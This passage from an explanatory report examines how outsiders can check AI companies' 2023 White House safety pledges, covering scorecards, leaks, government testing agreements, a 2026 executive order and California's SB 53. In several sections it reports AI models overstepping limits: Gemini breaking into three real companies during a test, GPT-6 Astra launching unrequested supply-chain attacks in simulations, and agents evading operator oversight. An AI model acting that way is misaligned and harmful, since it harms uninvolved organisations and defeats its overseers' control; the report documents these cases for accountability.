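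Four of the eight points for external red-teaming look too generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got theirs only for taking part in the August 2023 DEF CON exercise, before any of them had signed the pledges.

Even a well-supported positive score rests on the company's own account. The researchers credited only Google and Inflection with giving their trust and safety teams real authority. For Inflection, they relied on a document from 2023. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so the document can't show how much of that team remained at the end of the year.

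The researchers also credited a company for a helpful step even if it did something else that undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose this lenient rule to treat companies consistently, but it means a company could get the point while making the problem worse overall.

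All 30 questions count equally, so a company gets the same one point for offering free AI courses to students and workers as for running a programme to catch employees who steal model weights. Public reporting accounts for 7 of the questions and weight security for 3, so a company that cares mainly about its overall score would do better to publish a longer report than to hire more security engineers.

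### What a zero means

A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence to answer yes. A simple calculation shows how uninformative a zero can be.

Imagine 100 companies, half of which run an insider threat programme. One in five of those 50 companies announces its programme, and no company without one claims to have it. Then 10 companies announce a programme and 90 are silent. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 have a programme and 50 don't. The probability that a silent company has one is therefore

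40 / 90 ≈ 44%,

compared with 50% before anyone looked for evidence. A zero on this question should barely change a reader's mind.

The proportions in this example are invented, but the score sheets suggest that the problem is real. Only Anthropic earned the point for an insider threat programme with published evidence. According to the score sheets, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell related security services, but each got a zero because it had not clearly disclosed using such a service for its own AI models. The zeros were correct under the researchers' rules, but it would be surprising if none of these companies used the kind of protection it sells.

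A zero is much stronger evidence that a company lacks something if companies that have it normally say so publicly. The low scores on bug bounties surprised Wang and colleagues because companies have a natural incentive to advertise these schemes. Outsiders can't respond to a reward they have never heard of. Suppose again that half of 100 companies have a scheme, but that nine in ten of those advertise it. Then 45 companies advertise a scheme and 55 don't, and only 5 of those 55 have one. A zero therefore lowers the probability that a company has a scheme from 50% to about 9%.

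The sixth pledge was a promise to publish, so a company that released a model covered by the pledge and published nothing about the model's limitations broke the pledge. The scores of zero on public reporting therefore come closest to showing that companies broke a pledge.

A company's score can depend on which model the researchers chose. Microsoft lost a point because it had not published tests of its Phi-4 model for chemical, biological and similar dangers. Phi-4 is a small model, with 14 billion parameters, and was no more powerful than the industry frontier of 2023, let alone that of December 2024. If the July scope clause still applied to Microsoft, the company had never promised a report on Phi-4. Wang and colleagues chose each company's flagship partly because the September clause refers to a company's most advanced model, and they acknowledge that other models may have been in scope.

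### Is it fair to score disclosure?

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that, apart from the sixth pledge, the companies had not promised to publish information about how they carried out their pledges.

The researchers defend their approach partly by noting that the companies made these promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider it fairer to use only a company's own publications, because each company then controls its own score. On weight security, they point out that at least one company had published evidence on every question, which suggests that others could do the same.

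The first and last of these arguments are good reasons to want more disclosure, but not to treat a low score as a broken promise. The fairness argument is weaker because the companies' control over their scores also makes the scores hard to interpret. A company could raise its score by publishing a blog post about something it had done for years.

The overall findings largely agree with an earlier MIT Technology Review survey of the first seven signatories. This agreement provides only limited reassurance, because both studies depended on what companies were willing to disclose.

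### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues found that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the pledges or inform the public about them. This is their firmest finding because it doesn't depend on guesses about what the companies did in private.

The researchers recommended that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. A red-teaming pledge, for example, could set a minimum number of days of outside testing and require a record of that testing.

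The researchers also wanted each company's pledges to fit that company, but all 16 signatories had made essentially the same promises. The White House came closer to this in September 2024, when it collected separate pledges on AI-generated sexual images. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties that reflected the platforms they run.

Wang and colleagues' last recommendation was to make pledges publicly verifiable. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a list of what it had done about each pledge. They were especially interested in whether companies had changed anything because of the pledges. Their scores can't show this, since a company that already ran a bug bounty in 2022 would get the same point as one that started one because of the pledge.

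If every company had to report regularly on matters such as whether it ran an insider threat programme, a missing answer would be much more informative, though the answers would still be the companies' own claims. Several signatories had already published progress reports, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of them. Meta, for instance, claimed credit for information sharing because it had published details of its models, while the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public.

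### Two other scorecards

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which some of the same researchers help run. The index scores AI developers each year on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself and its use in society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index's team had revised the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean companies became more secretive. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

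Developers can send the index's researchers unpublished information, which the researchers then make public. This can bring out new facts, but the public still has only the developers' word for them. A transparency score can also be narrow, because a company can be very open about how it builds its models and publish nothing about who can copy them. IBM ranked first in the index, but a year earlier Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence that it protected its model weights, and it had scored zero for security.

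In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts give nine companies letter grades in six areas, based on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its priorities influence what the index measures. One area, for example, is "existential safety", roughly how well a company is preparing for AI systems that could threaten humanity. No company got more than a D+ in that area, and six failed. The companies did better in information sharing, where the best grade was a B+ and none failed.

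Anthropic ranked first in the July 2026 edition with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's summary, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reports failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company used a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers.

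Small differences in score can change a grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. A C+ usually starts at 2.3 in the American system, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. A Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter reports that OpenAI received a C+ in the previous edition. Someone comparing only the letters could think OpenAI had become noticeably less safe, even though its score may have dropped by as little as 0.02.

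The institute also surveys the companies, so its graders can consider more than the companies have published. This is useful for topics that companies rarely discuss on their websites. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the graders can't inspect the records behind them. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The index is a poor guide to the 2023 pledges. It covers nine companies, at least three of which (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) never signed, so it omits at least ten of the sixteen signatories. It also grades many things that the pledges do not mention.

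Scorecards are much better at tracking what companies promise. According to Axios, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can check a finding like this by comparing the old policy with the new one. The 2023 pledges did not include a promise to pause, so the change did not break them.

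A scorecard can also put pressure on companies through publicity, even if it can't verify what they do. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use in different ways.

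### How researchers tested the chemical industry's promises

Researchers had much better evidence when they examined Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. At the end of the 1980s, the industry's main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to adopt principles and codes on health, safety and the environment. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

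Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect on pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They could do so because a separate 1986 law required manufacturing plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government every year. This requirement applied to plants above certain thresholds for staff and chemical use, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. The government published the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

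King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996, which began before Responsible Care did. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some are much more dangerous than others. Because large plants normally pollute more than small ones, they also estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry. A plant that released more than expected counted as relatively dirty. They then combined the results for each company's plants and compared members of the programme with other companies over time.

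Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions fell across the industry in these years, so a member could truthfully have reported that its pollution had gone down since it joined. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had not made members improve faster.

This evidence has weaknesses. Companies often estimated their emissions rather than measuring them, though the law allowed penalties for failing to report properly. Members also differed from non-members in ways that a statistical comparison may not fully account for. The database covered pollution, while Responsible Care also dealt with matters such as transport and worker safety.

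Still, King and Lenox could examine what the chemical plants released, but Wang and colleagues could examine only what AI companies had published about themselves. They also had no comparable figures for companies that never signed, or for the signatories before July 2023. Testing the security pledge in a similar way would require, for example, yearly figures from every large AI developer on how many people could copy its model weights.

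## What did journalists and insiders bring to light?

Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports from their scores, though these contain some of the most revealing evidence about the companies. Reporters and former employees exposed a hurried safety test, a hack that OpenAI had not made public, and contracts that discouraged departing staff from criticising their employer. Much of this would probably have stayed secret otherwise, but none of it proves that a company broke one of the eight pledges.

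### Asking the companies

In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep their pledges, and six answered. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024), a summary of the resulting article, reports progress on red-teaming and watermarks. But it was unclear whether the companies would have done the same work without the pledges.

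The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, sent signatories a more detailed request in December 2024. It asked what specific actions they had taken on each pledge, with links to any public evidence. It also asked about a separate accord on AI and elections, which 27 companies had signed that February. The center published the correspondence, which opens with Amazon's answer (Schrantz, 2025). Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI also answered on the White House pledges. Microsoft had signed both agreements, but after discussions with the center it sent a long answer about only the elections accord.

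The Brennan Center asked the companies about each numbered pledge. On security, Amazon described how customers could protect their own data but did not mention model weights. Google wrote that it stores its models on its own infrastructure and applies its own security framework, but it did not mention a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. The companies may have had these protections, but a government official with the same answers would have had to ask for more information.

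Inflection's answer was more informative. In reply to an email, the company wrote that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff with additional background checks handle them. Wang and colleagues had given Inflection no point for restricting access to its weights, but their cut-off was sixteen days before this reply.

Inflection also wrote that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams to evaluate our AI models". Eighteen months earlier, it had promised testing by independent experts. Companies rarely invent facts that make them look bad, so this is fairly credible evidence that Inflection had done little such testing, although it also referred vaguely to "independent audits" in the same answer. It doesn't prove that Inflection broke its pledge, because the July scope clause covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and Inflection had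 described its main model of early 2024 as approaching GPT-4's performance.

Stability AI reported that it had set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it signed. If it released a model in between that outperformed its earlier ones, the September clause would have covered that model, and the company might have had no proper in-house testing for it. But staff may have tested models informally before then, so a checker would ask for the test records from those months.

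OpenAI described a bug bounty that paid outsiders between $200 and $20,000 for reporting vulnerabilities. It did not mention Stein-Perlman's criticism, made to Transformer six months earlier, that the scheme excluded problems with the models themselves. He said the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta also excluded important safety problems, such as jailbreaks. A bug bounty's published rules are good evidence of what the company does, because they determine which reports it will pay for. But Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was worded so vaguely that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably satisfied it.

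The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) graded companies on the elections accord but not on the White House pledges. Twelve of the accord's 27 signatories had answered the center's request, while 85% had given Senator Mark Warner some information when he asked about the accord. Companies were evidently more willing to answer a senator than a research institute, though neither could compel them.

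For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center "assumed good faith" and accepted the companies' claims as truthful without checking them. Its highest grade was therefore "commitment met per self-report". The center recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits.

Some information never reached the public. Before sending its answer, Stability AI asked the center for a short call to give "off record context", and readers of the correspondence cannot know what the company said.

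### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to one week to meet a May launch date. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One of them said "We basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

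OpenAI did not dispute that the tests took a week. A member of the team responsible for them told the Post that a week was enough, but acknowledged that the company had "squeezed" the schedule. He said staff had practised the tests in the weeks before and had human evaluators ready in several cities. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments. Fortune (2024) later reported, from its own sources, that staff had nine days.

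The two sides therefore agreed on roughly what happened but disagreed about whether it was good enough. The first pledge can't settle this because it sets no minimum length for testing. Many of the dismayed employees had also expected the model to pass. The story is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that it broke its promise.

OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4o fell outside the scope clause of the White House commitments. That argument is harder to make because Held cited the commitments when defending the tests, which suggests that the company thought they applied.

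If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would apparently have changed which version the public got, but not necessarily the launch date. The plan may have been safe, depending on how thoroughly the team had tested the earlier version, but an official would have needed the earlier results to find out.

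The White House could do little in response to the story. A spokeswoman told the Post that Biden expected companies to meet their commitments, but no agency was responsible for checking whether OpenAI had done so.

### The break-in OpenAI did not announce

Earlier that month, the New York Times had reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology. In The Star's version of the report, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), two people familiar with the incident said the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

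OpenAI executives told employees in April 2023 that a hacker had stolen internal details about the company's AI, and they also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

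The break-in does not show that OpenAI violated the third pledge. Staff learned of it about three months before OpenAI signed, the hacker apparently did not get any model weights, and the pledge does not require companies to report thefts.

But OpenAI decided on its own that the hacker had no foreign ties, a question the FBI is much better placed to investigate. When the White House collected security pledges in the summer of 2023, it may not have known that one of the companies had just lost technical secrets. If it didn't know, officials lacked an obvious reason to ask for more precise wording.

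The story also included a dispute that outsiders could not resolve. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, had sent the board a memo after the break-in arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the company had cited leaking but fired him for political reasons. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Readers had only these two accounts, not the memo or the company security records that would have helped them judge who was right about the defences.

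### What departing employees could say

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

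The agreements are another reason to doubt that a lack of complaints meant there were no problems. The people who knew most about OpenAI's testing often held shares in the company, and former employees who had signed couldn't explain why they were silent.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risks and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked that employees be able to go public without punishment if those channels failed. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treated the protest as a warning that OpenAI was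 building the opposite of the cautious culture it needed.

The letter did not accuse any company of skipping a particular test or leaving its weights unprotected, so it is weak evidence about compliance with the pledges. Its more useful point is that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Breaking a voluntary pledge was not in itself illegal either, so an employee who discovered that a company was ignoring the third pledge could not count on whistleblower law for protection unless the same conduct broke some other rule.

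Employees now have somewhat more freedom to speak out. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms for most former staff in May 2024. Two months later, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had contained similar terms and said people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. A California law in force since January 2026 also protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

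Confidentiality agreements are a separate obstacle. Someone released from a non-disparagement term can say publicly that the company's testing was poor, but publishing the test results to prove it may still breach a duty to keep company information secret.

### The page Anthropic took down

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House pledges from the transparency section of its website. The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies' published policies, had noticed the change. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the pledges and that its website still described its progress. It also said it would add a section linking that progress to the pledges, to prevent confusion.

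No pledge required a company to keep the text online, so removing it was not a breach. Anthropic's statement that it remained committed is better evidence of its position than a missing page. But the company did not announce the change, and readers might not have noticed it if a group had not compared versions. In July 2026 Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments still did not link its practices to the White House pledges.

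Removing the text may also weaken any FTC deception case, because a page that Anthropic took down in early 2025 is little evidence of what the company was telling customers in 2026.

Anyone can check this kind of evidence by comparing a page with an archived copy, without relying on an anonymous source. But it covers only what a company once chose to publish. The Midas Project could see that Anthropic had deleted a promise about insider threats, but not whether Anthropic had closed the programme.

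### Gemini's three break-ins

In May 2026, one of Google's Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking abilities. The public learned of this four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked Google about it. The model was supposed to attack a simulated company, but that company had the same name as a real one, and the test had unintended internet access. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found in public online repositories in the other two.

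Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google confirmed them on 18 September, about seven weeks later. It said it had not needed to disclose them because they caused no harm, and that Gemini had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. A Google vice-president said the model had mistaken the three websites for targets within the scope of its test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

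Google's argument has some merit, because serious errors might get less attention if every harmless error in a test required an announcement. But Google itself had judged the break-ins harmless, and outsiders would need the model's logs to check that judgment. Jack Cable, who heads the security company Corridor, considered the lack of damage irrelevant because models were leaving their assigned tasks and carrying out real attacks.

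The second pledge did not require Google to inform the public. A Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. If those authorities included the US government, Google may have done what the pledge calls for. Confirming this would require knowing whom Google told, when, and how much it disclosed.

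Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until 18 September, Google was one of the few leading AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse. Google had known about its own incidents since July, but anyone comparing the companies by their public record in August would have thought its models behaved better in tests than those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

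Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An official with the power to question this one contractor could have learned about incidents at four signatories, including those the companies had not announced.

### Why exposure is a poor measure

Good reporting can establish that something happened, especially when the company confirms it, as OpenAI and Google did, but not how often such things happen. Reporters don't work from a random sample of safety tests and may never hear about the ones that went smoothly.

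Leaks also depend on how many people know a secret. Suppose two companies each rush a safety test, and that every employee who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of telling a reporter. If 50 people at the first company know, the probability that at least one of them talks is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If only five people know at the second company, it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

The companies did the same thing, but the first is more than six times as likely to end up in the news. Employees influence each other, so their chances of leaking are not really independent, but a small, loyal team will still usually leak less than a large, unhappy one.

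Staff departures may partly explain why OpenAI features in so many of the stories from 2024. According to Fortune, around half of its safety-focused staff had left in the months before August of that year. Some of them were willing to talk, and many reporters wanted to speak to them. OpenAI may also have had worse practices than its competitors, but the number of stories isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Far less has come out about testing at signatories such as Cohere, IBM or Salesforce, and that tells an outsider very little about how well they test.

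Reporters also have trouble showing that nothing happened. A newspaper could interview ten engineers who had never heard of anyone stealing model weights, but an intruder might have escaped their notice. To rule out a theft, someone would need the access logs and some assurance that they were complete.

### Did publicity change the companies' behaviour?

Even if the press can't measure compliance, the fear of exposure may make companies behave better. There is some evidence for this, and OpenAI's exit agreements are probably the clearest case. The day after Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within a week, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the terms. They had existed for years, so the publicity probably prompted the change.

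One company's disclosure can also lead another to look for problems. Anthropic said it discovered break-ins by its own models during a review prompted by OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September 2026, after a summer of such stories, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed cases of misbehaviour by its models. Public pressure probably contributed, though the company was also facing official investigations by then.

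The evidence on testing is less encouraging. Held told the Post in 2024 that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. A shorter test can be better, so the report doesn't prove that OpenAI went back on its word. But the story about GPT-4o probably didn't produce a lasting increase in testing time.

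Google said nothing publicly about the Gemini break-ins until a reporter asked, even though it could see how a competitor had handled a similar problem. Anthropic had published its own account of very similar incidents at almost the same time as Irregular told Google about the break-ins.

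## Have later testing agreements and laws given governments a way to check?

Governments can now find out more about AI companies than they could in 2023, but they can seldom tell whether a company kept one of the eight pledges. Officials in Britain and the United States test many leading models before release, if the companies agree. California can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own published safety plan. The European Commission can demand internal documents and fine a company that withholds them. The Californian and European rules come closest to letting governments check what a company did, but they enforce newer duties and do not apply retroactively to 2023.

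### Britain's access to new models

The UK launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test emerging types of AI. Leading AI companies had agreed to partner with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also announced that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared any models with the institute before releasing them. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a summary of the report in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

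Politico's count may have been incomplete, because it relied on unnamed sources and companies rarely announce who is testing an unreleased model. Even if the count was right, it is hard to say that the companies broke a promise, because Sunak's announcement did not specify which models the institute would see or how long before release.

The institute's own publications don't settle the matter. It published its first results in May 2024, but the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* describes the tests behind them as an exercise on models that were already public. (The institute changed its name in February 2025.)

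Access later improved, and the institute began routinely testing advanced models before release. But in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official explaining that "they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

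Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this access would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). No British law requires a company to hand over a model. The September dispute suggests that access can also depend on the company's home government, even when the company is willing.

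### What a test of GPT-6 Astra can establish

De Zoete's letter to the committee also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Next Web reported one of the results in September. The institute ran the model in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that other organisations rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

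A government needs this kind of evidence to decide how to prepare for Astra, but the figure is very little help in judging whether OpenAI kept the red-teaming pledge. Astra would have attacked the simulated targets equally often whether OpenAI had spent months on similar tests and found the same behaviour or had run no such tests. The institute would need OpenAI's own records to find out what the company did.

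The test does show that OpenAI let outside experts examine the model before release. If the institute finds a danger that the company's system card does not mention, the company also has to explain whether it missed the danger or left it out. But testing would not reveal how many employees can copy Astra's weights, or whether OpenAI has told governments about every break-in by its agents.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that the UK AI Safety Institute's approach did not provide proper assurance even that AI systems were safe. It proposed paying more attention to the context in which people use a system.

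### Testing agreements in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five companies except xAI had made the 2023 pledges.

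The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Companies often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing on classified systems. The government therefore has far more competence and better access to models than it did when the companies made their pledges.

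The total of 40 does not show whether CAISI tested nearly every important model or tested a few of them many times. A list of the models that companies chose not to submit would make the total more useful.

NIST's announcement describes access to models but mentions no right to see a company's access logs, test plans or incident records, and no penalty for withholding a model. NIST expects the agreement to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to fix if CAISI finds a problem.

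The agreements fill one gap in information sharing. The 2023 pledge did not name an office to receive reports, but the commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. A company that discovers a dangerous capability now has an obvious place to report it, though it can still choose not to.

Later in 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the change followed an order to federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* says that the center has stopped publishing its assessments.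 If so, officials may still be learning a good deal about new models, but outsiders can't use the results to check companies' claims.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

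In one classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA has experience of hacking, so it is better placed to make that decision than a company applying the phrase "overall more powerful" from the 2023 pledges. But because the process is classified, outsiders can't tell where the threshold lies or whether a particular model crosses it.

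The other is a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, provide access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports described this as 30 days before public release, but the partners could get the model well before the public does.

Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so a company that gave officials the full period would just meet the 20 working days that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But the order sets a maximum and no minimum, so a company that gave them two days would still comply.

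The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. Unlike Biden's Executive Order 14110, it requires no reports from companies. The government's early access covers only the hacking part of the red-teaming pledge. That access is subject to appropriate protections against insiders who might steal a model, but the order does not address whether the company itself has such protections.

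Officials finished the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but chose not to publish it. The order did not require publication, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

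It may be reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass or to score just below the threshold. That reason is weaker for basic rules, such as how long officials get with a model. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

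In June 2026 the US government used compulsory powers, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took the models off the market, and the government then worked with the company on stronger security before they became available (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A company facing such a restriction has a strong reason to show officials its defences. But export controls regulate who may receive a technology, and using them to block a model does not establish whether its developer kept an earlier promise.

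### A federal definition of an incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action without instruction and compromises the limits or oversight its operator has set. They also define a near-miss. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat an action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it with hidden instructions, so it is not primarily a control incident.

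According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies say companies should report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and an NSA centre, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. This is much clearer than the 2023 promise to work toward sharing information about safety risks. The Medicare breach, for example, would probably count as a reportable incident.

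But the practices create no new duty to report incidents, so a company can leave one out without breaking a rule. The practices would be much more useful if a law or contract required companies to follow them.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis described the law as a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

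These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. A company still writes its own promises, but the state can now enforce them. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

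SB 53 improves on the security pledge but only partly solves the secrecy problem. Companies can remove sensitive details from the published framework, but they must keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general could compare the promise with the company's records in a later investigation, but the law does not give officials a routine right to enter a company and inspect its servers.

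Companies normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrow. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. A model deceiving its developers to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

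Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This gives the state some information about unreleased models, though again in the company's own words.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work as employees involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report suspected violations of the law to the attorney general. Such an employee who discovered that their company was ignoring the security measures in its published framework would therefore have more protection than one who discovered in 2024 that it was ignoring the White House pledges.

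### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

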